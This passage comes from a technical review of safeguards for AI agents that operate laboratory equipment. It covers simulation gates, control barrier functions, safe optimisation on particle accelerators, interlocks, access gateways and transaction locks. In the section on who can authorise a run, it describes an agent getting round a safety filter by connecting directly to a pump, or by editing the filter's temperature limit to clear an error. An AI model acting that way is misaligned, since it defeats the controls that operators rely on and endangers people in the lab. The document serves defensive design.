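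A script with one such decision has two paths, and the simulation follows only one of them. Each further decision can double the number of paths, just as each on-off item doubles the number of states in model checking. A script with *n* measurements, each with two possible results, therefore has up to 2ⁿ paths. Simulating them all soon becomes impractical, even at one second per path.

| Measurements that affect later steps | Possible paths | Time to simulate them all |
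|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

If a script repeats a step until a measurement gives a certain result, the number of paths may have no upper limit.

Taking many measurements does not by itself cause the problem. The calibration scans that Riesebos and Brown used in their tests measure 100 times at each of 20 settings, for a total of 2,000 measurements. But the equipment performs the same operations whatever the detector finds, so one trace describes every possible run.

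Let *T*(*m*) be the trace of a script when its measurements return the results *m*. The gate checks *T*(*m*₀), where *m*₀ is the set of results that the simulator assumes. Proving the script safe would require showing that *T*(*m*) stays within the limits for every possible *m*. If *T*(*m*) is the same for every *m*, checking one trace is enough. If it varies, other traces could exceed the limits even when *T*(*m*₀) passes.

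Automatic approval is therefore valid only for scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements. The syntax screen rejects scripts in which it recognises such a dependence. This rules out automatic approval when the equipment must react to a measurement within microseconds, such as when resetting an ion according to its measured state. The agent can still adapt between scripts by reading the results of one before writing the next. In the hotplate example, it would first run a script that only reads the probe, then submit a second script that sets the power to 100%, which the gate would block.

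Another solution is to inspect both sides of every "if" without running the script. BioScript's compiler does this for dangerous mixtures, which is why its proof covers every branch. Checking a limit on single commands this way doesn't require following every path, because a script with 30 decisions can have a billion paths but only 30 commands that depend on those decisions. Limits on totals are harder to check because a total depends on the path, as with the refills in BioScript's DNA-copying program. BioScript is also a small language designed to be easy to analyse, whereas a Python script can do almost anything.

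*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI agents write for physical equipment, lists simulation gates and formal verification as separate kinds of check. Like a simulation, though, a formal guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system.

### PRISM: simulating the robots

A laboratory that moves plates and liquids needs a different simulation from one that fires lasers. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago in which language models plan an experiment and write the instructions for several robots. The instructions first run in a 3D simulation of the laboratory, using the same control software that operates the real robots.

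The simulation stops if robots collide, an arm can't reach a position, or an arm tries to pick up a plate that isn't there. It then returns a description of the error to the model, which tries again.

The main test was a PCR, a procedure that copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. A robot arm has to carry a plate between machines that fill it, seal it, heat it, peel off the seal and measure the result. Of the six models, only GPT-5 wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt. The other five left out the steps that open the heating machine and the plate reader before the plate is inserted. With the simulation's error messages, all five produced a physically possible protocol within three attempts. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

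Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find its errors without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that would put two plates in the reader at once. The model found this conflict when asked to review its work, and fixed it after two revisions. It then declared the protocol ready, but had missed two errors that the simulation would have caught. The robot would have pushed plates into closed machines and held some plates the wrong way round.

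The simulation missed a different kind of error in a protocol written by the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The protocol passed every check but left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate. The plate reader needs the seal removed to give a correct result. PRISM does not simulate liquids, chemistry or biology, so it accepts a sealed plate as long as nothing collides. A researcher therefore has to review the final protocol.

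The team ran one PCR protocol on the real robots, and the results were consistent with those from the same test done by hand. A longer procedure, for staining cells, passed only in simulation and review by an expert.

### VERID: simulating the liquids

VERID, Google's system, simulates the liquids as well as the machines, though only as a kind of bookkeeping. Besides volumes and pipette tips, its digital twin keeps track of liquid heights and elapsed time. When an agent proposes a block of commands, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the block on the copy. It checks the block again just before sending it to the equipment, because the bench may have changed in the meantime. (Stopping another job from changing it after that requires locks, which a later section covers.)

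*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* reports three case studies on a real liquid-handling robot, all with dyed water. In one, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead.

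This fixed the collision but introduced an error that the simulation could not detect. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, and the film later washed into the samples, adding about 41% to the intended amount of dye. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, but it looked faulty because its result differed from the others. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry.

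In another case study, the robot was supposed to halve the concentration of each dye at every step. Dye settled at the bottom of the wells, where the tips drew it up again, so for most dyes each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. The twin had recorded the volumes correctly but assumed perfect mixing. A person found the cause on video. After the agent raised the tips and changed how they mixed, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

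| | PRISM | VERID |
|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | Movements of robots, collisions, reach, presence of plates | Volumes, liquid heights, pipette tips, shapes of containers, time |
| What it leaves out | Liquids, chemistry, biology | Settling of dye, films inside tips |
| Results from real equipment | One PCR procedure | Three case studies with dyed water |
| Results from simulation only | Staining of cells | – |

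VERID also applies its table of incompatible chemicals during the simulation, but tests with dyed water do not check this step. Neither system's published tests show how often its simulation would approve a dangerous command.

### When the simulation is wrong

The errors in VERID came from effects that the twin left out, but a simulator can also get wrong something that it includes. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote instructions for a machine that coats glass with very thin layers. The agent first practised on an emulator, a software copy of the machine. The emulator's valve did not behave like the real one, and the team had to correct an instruction to the agent that came from the emulator and was wrong for the machine. The first real run also paused because the machine didn't recognise a parameter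 name in the agent's instructions. The checking software had not tested the names.

Few studies measure how well passing a simulation predicts what happens on real equipment. In one robot study covered in the survey by Li and colleagues, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot. In another, on robotic endoscopy, replaying recorded data suggested that a controller would work, but it failed in all 16 physical attempts. These figures measure task success, not safety, and a failed task is often harmless. They still suggest that a laboratory should compare its simulator with its own equipment before relying on the simulator.

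*Safe-SDL* proposes using such comparisons to set safety margins. For example, if water must stay below 80 °C and the simulator can be wrong by up to 3 °C, the gate should approve only runs that stay below 77 °C in simulation. This works when the simulator models the relevant process and someone has measured its error. Heat from a reaction is harder to simulate, as the next section explains.

The trapped-ion gate avoids much of this difficulty because it compares commands, not predicted outcomes, with its limits. If a script sets a voltage, the simulator mostly has to record the number correctly. The operators have to know which voltages are safe, and they can learn this from manuals and measurements before they involve any agent.

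### Approving scripts in advance

Some laboratories leave most of the decision to run a command to a person. *AEcroscopyWave* (Liu, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which agents design experiments for microscopes. An agent can use registered commands and established procedures without a new code review. If it writes a new script, the script must run without errors on a virtual microscope and then be approved by a person. The team calls the virtual microscope a digital twin but explains that it simulates only the execution of the controls, to check the syntax. A pass shows only that the script runs, so the person has to judge whether it might harm the sample.

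An agent can also work mainly with scripts that people have already approved. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, describe an agent that maintains a quantum computer made of rubidium atoms. The agent decides which calibration to run and judges the results, while fixed software selects the approved script and sets the script's values within preset bounds. Separate software enforces other limits, such as how far a motor can move a mirror in one step. If a required check fails, the agent stops and asks a person.

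This agent completed more than 850 tasks on the real apparatus in 90 days, under the supervision of experimentalists. That is a much longer record than the trapped-ion system has, but Guo and colleagues did not compare the agent's safety with that of ordinary operation. The agent can help develop new scripts only with explicit permission. This restriction matters little to a laboratory that mostly repeats the same calibrations, but one that wants its agent to invent new experiments would need a person or a simulation gate to check each new script.

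## Physical limits on heat, pressure and motion

Preset limits on commands suit a laser, which stops when the script switches it off. But a chemical reaction can keep heating after the last command, so a command that was safe when the agent sent it may become dangerous later.

The vessel in this section is an invented example. A pump feeds a reagent into it, the reagent reacts at once and gives off heat, and a water jacket carries the heat away. The temperature *T*, in °C, changes each minute by

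*T*′ = 2*u* − 0.1(*T* − 20),

where *u* is the feed in millilitres per minute. Each millilitre adds 2 °C, and the cooling gets stronger as the vessel gets hotter. The vessel must not exceed 80 °C.

Suppose a checker allows any feed rate up to 5 mL/min, and the agent requests 5 mL/min. The vessel starts at 20 °C and passes 80 °C after about nine minutes, even though the checker examined the agent's only command and found it within the limit.

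A lower cap of 3 mL/min would help, because heating and cooling balance at 80 °C and the temperature never goes higher. But this cap also slows the feed at the start, when the vessel is cold and could take more, and it stays the same if the cooling weakens. With half the cooling, 3 mL/min would take the vessel towards 140 °C.

### A limit that depends on the temperature

A control barrier function sets the limit according to the current state of the equipment. The method starts with a function *h*(*x*), where the state *x* is a list of everything relevant, such as temperatures, pressures and positions. The safe set contains every state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For the vessel, *x* is just the temperature, and

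*h* = 80 − *T*,

which is the number of degrees left before the limit.

The method also needs the dynamics, which describe how the state changes:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*.

Here *f*(*x*) is what the system does without any command, and *g*(*x*) is how strongly the command *u* affects it. In the vessel, *f* is the cooling, −0.1(*T* − 20), and *g* is 2.

The barrier condition is

*h*′ ≥ −γ*h*,

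where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and γ is a positive number that an engineer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out. With γ = 0.2 per minute and 10 °C left, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute. At the limit, it may not rise at all. As long as the condition holds, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

Since *h*′ = −*T*′, the condition for the vessel becomes

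2*u* − 0.1(*T* − 20) ≤ 0.2(80 − *T*).

At 70 °C, the cooling removes 5 °C per minute and the condition allows a rise of 2 °C per minute. The feed may therefore add up to 7 °C per minute, which corresponds to a feed rate of 3.5 mL/min. At 80 °C, the cooling removes 6 °C per minute and no rise is allowed, so the maximum feed rate is 3 mL/min.

A filter between the agent and the pump applies this condition throughout the run. It sets the feed rate to the permitted value closest to the agent's request, by minimising (*u* − *u*<sub>agent</sub>)² over every *u* that meets the condition. At 70 °C, the filter passes a request for 2 mL/min unchanged and reduces a request for 10 mL/min to 3.5 mL/min.

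The filter is a fixed rule outside the model. It can serve as a hard boundary if the pump accepts commands only from the filter and the feed stops when the thermometer fails. But it can change the experiment. If the agent orders 10 mL/min for six minutes, starting at 20 °C, the vessel receives about 28 mL instead of 60. The filter has to report this change, or the agent will interpret the results as if all 60 mL had been added.

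### When the equations are wrong

Suppose limescale in the jacket halves the cooling, but the filter still uses the old cooling rate. At 80 °C the filter allows 3 mL/min, which adds 6 °C per minute, but the jacket now removes only 3 °C per minute. The vessel heats by 3 °C per minute and passes the limit.

The filter reduces the feed further as the temperature rises. If the agent keeps requesting more than the filter allows, the vessel settles at 100 °C, which is lower than the 140 °C under the fixed cap but still 20 °C too hot.

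An engineer can guard against this by designing the filter for the weakest cooling that seems plausible.

| Temperature (°C) | Maximum feed if the filter assumes full cooling (mL/min) | Maximum feed if it assumes half (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 70 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 80 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The cautious version keeps the vessel within its limit in both cases. But when the cooling works properly, the vessel levels off at 68 °C even if the agent requests more, so a chemist who needs 75 °C cannot get it.

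The guarantee also assumes that the filter measures and acts continuously, but real equipment does so at intervals. How much this matters depends on γ. With γ = 0.2, one check per minute is enough for the vessel. With γ = 2, the filter would allow 12.5 mL/min at 70 °C, and the vessel would reach 89 °C before the next check.

### Heat and motion that a command cannot stop

Many real reagents don't react at once as the invented one does, so unreacted material can build up in the vessel, for example if the mixture was too cold at first. Closing the feed then does not stop the heating. Suppose the vessel is at 60 °C and holds 20 mL of unreacted reagent. If all of it reacts too quickly for the jacket to remove the heat, the temperature rises by 40 °C to about 100 °C, even with the pump off.

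The function *h* = 80 − *T* was the wrong choice for this reaction, because it counts the vessel as safe with 20 °C to spare. A better function includes the heat still to come. If *m* is the unreacted amount in millilitres, then

*h* = 80 − *T* − 2*m*.

For this vessel *h* is −20, so a filter using *h* would have restricted the feed much earlier. The filter doesn't require the reaction rate, because the reaction only converts stored heat into temperature, but it does require *m*, which a thermometer cannot measure. A laboratory could estimate *m* with a spectrometer or from the heat released so far. The function would also be wrong if a second reaction, such as the product decomposing, started at a higher temperature.

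A moving robot arm poses a similar problem, with speed in place of unreacted reagent. An arm travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 1 metre per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 centimetres. If the arm is moving towards a glass door 20 centimetres away, no command can prevent the collision. The function *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *d* is the distance to the door, is already negative.

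### Safe-SDL and the catalyst case

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, proposes control barrier functions for self-driving laboratories. It borrows the idea of an operating domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which the car may drive itself. For a laboratory, the domain is the set of states *x* for which

*c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) ≤ 0 for every constraint *i*.

Constraints can cover temperature, pressure, chemical compatibility, areas that a robot must not enter, and the order of steps. Safe-SDL adds a barrier condition for each safety limit, and its filter picks the command closest to the agent's request that satisfies every condition. The filter would run on dedicated hardware, below the simulation and the transaction protocol that authorise each operation.

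With this design, sometimes no command will satisfy every condition at once, so the laboratory also needs a predefined emergency procedure. A barrier function also has to change smoothly with the state. This suits limits on temperature and pressure, but a rule such as not mixing acid with bleach still needs a symbolic check.

In Safe-SDL's main chemical example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst in a single dose. A simulation predicts that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the temperature stays within its limits.

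Safe-SDL calls this "a documented intervention" on the UniLabOS platform, but it does not name the chemicals or report any measured temperatures. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes the platform and four case studies: liquid handling, an organic synthesis, battery electrolyte production, and water electrolysis. None of them includes the catalyst case or an averted runaway reaction, one that heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it. Safe-SDL also states that empirical results from deployments will come in later versions. It is mainly a design proposal, and the catalyst case is best read as an illustration.

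Even as an illustration, the case does not show a barrier function correcting commands during a run, because the simulation rejects the command before the run starts. The chemistry is also questionable. Slow addition works well for a reagent that reacts as it arrives, because little of it builds up. But a catalyst isn't used up by the reaction it speeds up, so if the other ingredients are already in the vessel, the catalyst added so far can keep them reacting after the dosing stops.

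UniLabOS reports one automatic response to a physical measurement on real equipment. During the electrolysis, dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, which could have damaged the catalyst. The software switched the cell from a constant current of 1.5 amperes to a constant voltage of 1.82 volts, and the current fell to about 0.69 amperes. The software switched back once the water had recovered. This runtime monitor switches between two modes, which is simpler than a barrier function, and the evidence for it is a single event.

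### Language models that propose barrier functions

Finding a suitable *h* is easy for one temperature and gets much harder when several variables affect one another. Language models can now suggest candidates, and a separate program then tries to prove them correct. A bad suggestion wastes time but does no harm if the laboratory uses only functions the program has proved correct.

The proof usually concerns a system with a fixed controller, such as the vessel with its filter. It has to establish three things:

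- *h* ≥ 0 in every state in which the system may start;
- *h* < 0 in every unsafe state;
- whenever *h* = 0, the system moves back towards the safe side.

Together, these properties mean the system can never cross from a starting state to an unsafe one. A function that has them is called a barrier certificate.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 100 sets of equations with one to eight variables. In 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. One agent looks for a similar problem the system has already solved, and a second proposes a function. A third tests the function at 5,000 points and, if it passes, sends it to an SMT solver to check all possible states. Failures go back to the second agent as feedback.

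This system solved 90 of the 100 problems with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 41 from a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17. Both models are old by late 2026. The ten problems left unsolved with Claude Sonnet 4 were highly nonlinear, and on some of them the solvers failed as well as the model.

These proofs vary in how much they establish. When a solver cannot handle an expression such as a cosine, the BarrierBench system may replace it with an approximation, and the proof then covers slightly different equations. Some of the controllers also have unlimited strength, including one that can push each of four variables in either direction. The pump in the heated vessel, however, can only add reagent, so a proof that relied on removing some would not apply to it.

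*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, accepting a function only if a solver rules out every counterexample to the exact conditions or the proof passes in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The language model can write the proof but cannot change the statement it has to prove.

One of their examples has two variables and a controller of limited strength. The model proposed

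*h* = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂²,

so the safe set is a disc of radius 1. Every starting state lies within 0.6 of the centre, and every unsafe state is more than 1.8 away. Solvers confirmed this, and also that the controller stays within its limits. The remaining condition, that the system moves inwards at the edge of the disc, contained a cosine, and the solver ran out of time. The model then wrote a proof in Lean. Its first two attempts failed on technical errors, and the third showed that *h* rises at a rate of more than 0.3 everywhere on the edge.

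LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 63 when the model had one attempt without feedback. The problems cover stability as well as safety, and 25 have five or more variables. LLM2Cert also solved eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench had left open. Its lower percentage therefore does not mean it is the weaker system.

Among 51 of the problems, older tools had verified 19 under their own conditions, which sometimes tolerated small errors or left out part of the state space. Only 11 of those 19 results held under the stricter, exact conditions.

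Both benchmarks consist of equations and include no tests on equipment. A proof for the heated vessel would assume that the cooling coefficient is 0.1, the thermometer is accurate, the pump delivers what the filter specifies, and the reagent reacts at once. If limescale halved the coefficient, the proof would no longer apply. It is better to prove the result for every coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1, which a solver can do by treating the coefficient as another variable. The engineer still has to know that 0.05 is the worst case.

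### Limits on which experiments to try

A filter acts once a run has started, but a laboratory can also restrict which runs take place. Many self-driving laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the results of untested settings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The optimiser then picks settings that look promising or whose results would greatly improve the model.

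Some limits are known in advance. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022) gives the example of a reaction that can't get hotter than its solvent's boiling point. The optimiser can search up to 100 °C in water but only up to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. It applies this simple rule before it proposes an experiment.

Physical limits are harder to enforce when nobody knows beforehand which settings are dangerous. In ordinary constrained optimisation, only the final answer has to stay within the limits, and earlier trials may exceed them. *ECCBO* (2024) reports that in earlier tests on a simulated reactor, one such method often operated far beyond safe limits until its next update. Safe Bayesian optimisation instead requires every trial to be safe.

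*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of the method on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. In the larger test, the optimiser adjusted magnets in a proton accelerator to reduce the number of particles straying from the beam. Stray particles can damage the machine, so interlocks stop the beam when a reading exceeds its limit. The team gave the optimiser 224 of these readings as constraints.

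The optimiser starts from settings that operators know to be safe. For each reading *i*, it learns a function *g*<sub>*i*</sub> of the magnet settings, scaled so that 0 is the limit. It may try new settings only if

upper estimate of *g*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ −τ for every *i*,

where the upper estimate is a deliberately pessimistic prediction and τ is a safety margin. Settings far from any measurement have uncertain predictions, so the optimiser treats them as unsafe. Each measurement makes nearby predictions more certain, and the set of permitted settings grows. The team also limited the size of each step. Without this limit, tuning took about 1.5 times as long, because the machine needed longer to settle after large changes.

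The first test used a weak beam and five magnets. Two methods without safety constraints triggered interlocks, at steps 12 and 19, and a third crossed a warning level. The safe methods reduced the losses without triggering an interlock.

The second test used the full beam and 16 magnets. One version of the safe method finished two runs without triggering an interlock, but another version triggered one after 110 steps. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the statistical model was wrong or that a reading close to its limit fluctuated. This test used an earlier configuration that had no safety margin and combined all 224 readings into one constraint. The researchers recommend a larger margin, but warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the algorithm does not account for.

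The permitted set in this method is therefore an estimate that depends on how well someone chooses the settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also cites safety violations caused by wrong settings. At the Swiss accelerator, the interlock was the hard boundary, and the optimiser was meant to trigger it less often.

A simpler approach is to keep the search close to settings that already work. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a tool for SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan. The tool tries 40 combinations of three settings within a small region, then moves the region to the best combination and repeats. Experienced operators determined how large the region could be. The magnet settings also change in tiny steps, because a sudden change could make the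 machine abort the beam. In trials in late 2024, the tool improved the efficiency of injecting particles by up to 32%.

Both accelerator teams relied on conditions that may not hold in chemistry. Kirschner and colleagues chose ranges in which small changes in settings have only moderate effects, whereas a reaction near runaway can change abruptly with a few degrees or a little more reagent. Stopping the beam can also end a bad accelerator trial, but a vessel full of unreacted material may keep releasing heat after the optimiser detects the error.

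ECCBO, so far tested only in simulation, divides the work differently. The optimiser chooses a target for the quantity that has the limit, such as the concentration of a by-product, and a separate controller adjusts the reactor's temperature to hold that target. The optimiser can then avoid targets beyond the limit without having to learn which temperatures would break it. In the simulated reactor, it reached the best permitted value without trying any target beyond the limit. The method works only as well as the controller, which could still overshoot the target.

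### Protection that needs no software

A relief valve, usually held shut by a spring, opens when the pressure reaches a set level and closes again when the pressure falls. A rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure and then needs replacing. Neither depends on the agent, the filter or the power supply. Safe-SDL recommends both for high-pressure synthesis, sized for any credible overpressure.

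Deciding what is credible takes knowledge of the chemistry. A valve sized for solvent vapour may be too small for a reaction that rapidly produces gas, so an agent that proposes a new reaction can make an existing valve inadequate. The laboratory should record which reactions each valve was sized for and refer any others to a person. The valve also needs somewhere safe to discharge, since the vapour may be toxic or flammable.

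An interlock can act before the pressure gets that high. In the heated vessel, a separate thermostat could close the feed valve at 85 °C. The thermostat should have its own temperature probe, because if it shared one with the filter, a faulty probe would disable both. With the original, fast reagent, closing the valve stops the heating. If unreacted reagent has built up, the heating continues after the valve closes, so the vessel also needs emergency cooling or a way to stop the reaction chemically.

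The simplest protection for this vessel is a feed bottle that holds only 30 mL. Each millilitre adds 2 °C, so a full bottle can heat the vessel from 20 °C to at most 80 °C, even if the pump runs at full speed, the cooling fails completely and the reaction starts late. This limit holds only if the 2 °C figure is correct and nobody refills the bottle during the run, but it requires no sensor and no prediction of how the reaction will proceed. Safe-SDL likewise recommends limiting the total energy available in materials synthesis, where some processes heat a sample above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person to react.

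Interlocks can get in the way of legitimate work, such as testing the pump with plain water. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN has a similar problem, so its protection is linked to the state of the beam. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes a system that sends the rest of the machine's protection trusted information, including the beam's energy and intensity, and a flag showing whether the beam is in a predefined low-hazard range. When it is, operators may disable selected interlocks during setup, although even such a beam can still do some harm.

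A laboratory could do the same for its reactors, with one rule for water and another for reactive chemicals. The flag would have to come from a source more reliable than the agent's description of the vessel's contents, such as a valve position that shows which supply is connected.

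## Who can authorise a run, and what the agent cannot change

If an agent can open its own connection to the heated vessel's pump, it can order 10 mL/min directly, bypassing the filter that limits the feed. An agent could also change the 80 in the filter's settings file to 800, and the filter would then apply its condition correctly to the wrong number. Neither requires bad intent. An agent trying to restart a stalled run might edit the file just because that clears the error message.

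*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets agents operate instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The agents' commands go through a queue server, which carries out one operation at a time. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the server rejects the command because the scan occupies the only slot. This protection depends on everyone using the queue. The server can't block commands that bypass it, such as those from an operator moving the motor by hand or from a second program connected directly to the motor.

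The tool also has no approval step. Its designers left approval to the program that runs the agent, because that is where the operator is. This is reasonable, but if that program has no approval step either, the agent can move hardware without review.

### What the laboratory has to control

Du and colleagues recommend that the facility's control system include a gateway between the agent's computer and the equipment. By default, the agent has read-only access to a fixed list of values, and it can write only to the few that its task requires. This restriction holds even if the agent's code is changed or the agent writes a script that opens its own connection.

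Passwords and access keys should stay inside the services that need them. The agent can then request a measurement but has no key to log in to the instrument. Code that the agent writes should run under a low-privilege account that can read the experiment's input files but not change them.

Someone also has to be responsible for the limits. *Safe-SDL* makes scientists responsible for the aims of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and system integrators and vendors for the hardware that enforces them. The person who wants the result therefore doesn't also set the vessel's temperature limit, though in a small group one graduate student may have all three jobs. An agent can suggest a new limit, but the old one should apply until the person responsible for it changes it. If the agent remembers that someone approved a similar run last week, that should not count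 as approval for a new run.

A log should record who sent each command, its exact values, the result and any override by an operator. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or nobody could rely on it to find out what went wrong.

### Proving one small part

A laboratory has too much software to verify all of it formally, so Safe-SDL puts the final decision in a small "safety kernel" that people can check thoroughly. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied the same idea to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified software plans the robot's route. A separate program with a single rule requests a stop when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. An override program between the route planner and the wheels then replaces every movement command with a zero-speed command.

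The specification for the stop program is

always (if too close, then eventually stopped).

A model checker explored every behaviour of the stop program in a simplified environment and confirmed that it meets the specification. The researchers also proved the override program's logic correct in a version written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, but the robot runs a Python version. In a physical laboratory with cones and barrels, the robot stopped every time it came too close to an obstacle, including when the researchers moved obstacles during the run.

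This system is one of the few with both a formal proof and a test on real equipment, but the proof is weaker than the original requirement that the robot stop immediately. The model checker could not handle clock times, so the researchers replaced "immediately" with "eventually". A robot that stopped an hour after hitting the barrel would therefore satisfy the specification. The route planner and the stop program also share a computer and a distance sensor, so one fault could disable both. The researchers intend to separate them in a final version.

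The design also appears to fail open. The override program passes on movement commands unless it receives a stop request, so if the stop program crashed, the robot would keep driving. It would be safer to require a regular "all clear" signal and stop the robot when the signal is missing.

### When stopping is dangerous

Benjumea and colleagues note that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for example if it stops near a hazard. In a nuclear store, it could stop beside a strong source of radiation, where nobody can fetch it.

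The same problem can occur in a chemistry laboratory. Suppose the heated vessel is at 65 °C and contains 10 mL of a reagent that will react over the next hour. The reaction will release enough heat to warm the vessel by 20 °C, but the water jacket removes heat much faster than the reaction releases it, so the vessel cools. If someone pressed an emergency button that cut all power, including power to the cooling-water pump, the cooling would stop and the vessel would reach about 85 °C, which is over its limit.

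A safe stop for this vessel closes the feed but leaves the cooling and stirring on. Other equipment needs a different procedure, so a laboratory has to define a safe state for each machine and stage before the run. The checker can then start the right procedure instead of just cutting the power.

### An agent with a limited number of measurements

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an "authorization-bounded agent" that meets many of these requirements. The agent worked with an LC-MS instrument, which separates the substances in a sample and measures their masses. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, wanted to find which of six oxidising systems, in which of four amounts, produced the most of an organic dye. The agent proposed the mixtures, chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared all 28 wells by hand, including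 four controls.

Before the measurements, the agent drafts limits for the campaign and a researcher approves them once. The researcher also has to turn on a separate switch that lets the agent use the instrument.

| The agent may choose | People or laboratory services control |
|---|---|
| Which approved well to measure next | The approved wells and the maximum number of injections |
| Whether to repeat a measurement that looks faulty | The measurement method and the injection volume |
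| How to interpret and rank the results | The stored records, which the agent cannot delete |
| When to end the campaign | Access to the instrument and the emergency stop |

Each request goes through a series of fixed checks. Software in the agent's own service compares it with the campaign's limits and checks the switch and the emergency stop. The data server confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project. A service on the instrument's computer then reserves the instrument, checks that the method is on its own approved list, and rejects the request if the queue is full.

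On the real instrument, these checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on agent execution | 1 |

These refusals mostly prevented duplicates and conflicts, so they are evidence that the checks work in routine use but little evidence of how the system would handle a dangerous request. The agent did useful work within its limits. In one period of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate produced by far the most dye, and a separate analysis of the same data gave the same result.

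The limit on injections was less firm than it looked. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well and raised the limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and skipped the approval step. The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. Another 12 injections, 11 of them before the campaign's approval, did not count towards the limit. These gaps matter little when an injection is a fifth of a microlitre, but they would be serious if the limit were on the total amount of a reactive chemical.

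Nine of the 12 refusals came from checks in the agent's own service. The language model can't change these checks, but a bug in the service could disable both the campaign's budget check and its emergency stop. The instrument's computer would still reject an unapproved method, but according to Liu and colleagues' description, it does not check the budget. It would be safer to enforce the budget and the emergency stop on that computer too.

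The team did not test the emergency stop. It blocks new submissions but lets a running injection finish, which is reasonable for this instrument. The system does not check whether the chemistry is hazardous, so the people who reviewed the design and prepared the plate had to judge that.

Limits can also change how an agent works. The team later replayed the stored measurements in simulation with Claude Opus 5, varying the limit on injections. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, but in the one run that allowed all 28, it went through the plate in order and reached it at its 21st.

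### When the bench changes after a check

Suppose a checker confirms at 10:00 that a flask is empty and approves adding bleach to it. At 10:01, another job that also passed its check pours acid into the flask. At 10:02, the bleach goes in and produces chlorine, even though both checks were correct when the checker made them.

Safe-SDL's transaction protocol addresses this problem by borrowing the idea of a transaction from databases. It treats each operation as a group of steps that should either all succeed or have no effect.

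| Step | In the bleach example |
|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks to add bleach, and the system logs the request |
| Lock | The system reserves the flask and dispenser, then records their current state |
| Simulate | A digital twin runs the whole transfer, including the states along the way |
| Test | The system compares the simulated results with the safety limits |
| Execute | If the test passes, the dispenser adds the bleach while sensors monitor it |
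| Confirm | The system checks the actual result and releases the lock |

The lock makes the acid job wait. When its turn comes, its check detects bleach in the flask and blocks the acid. If any step fails, the system aborts the transaction and logs the failure.

A lock only stops programs that check it, and it can't stop a student from pipetting by hand. Du and colleagues recommend enforcing it as close to the hardware as possible, at a point that all commands from agents, scripts and operators' screens must pass through. Liquid can still evaporate or a mixture react while the simulation runs, so the system should reread the most important sensors just before it acts.

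A lock can also outlast the program that holds it. If a program crashes halfway through adding bleach to a flask, its lock must eventually expire, or the flask will stay blocked forever. But no other job should use the flask until someone has checked what is in it.

### Why a physical step has no undo button

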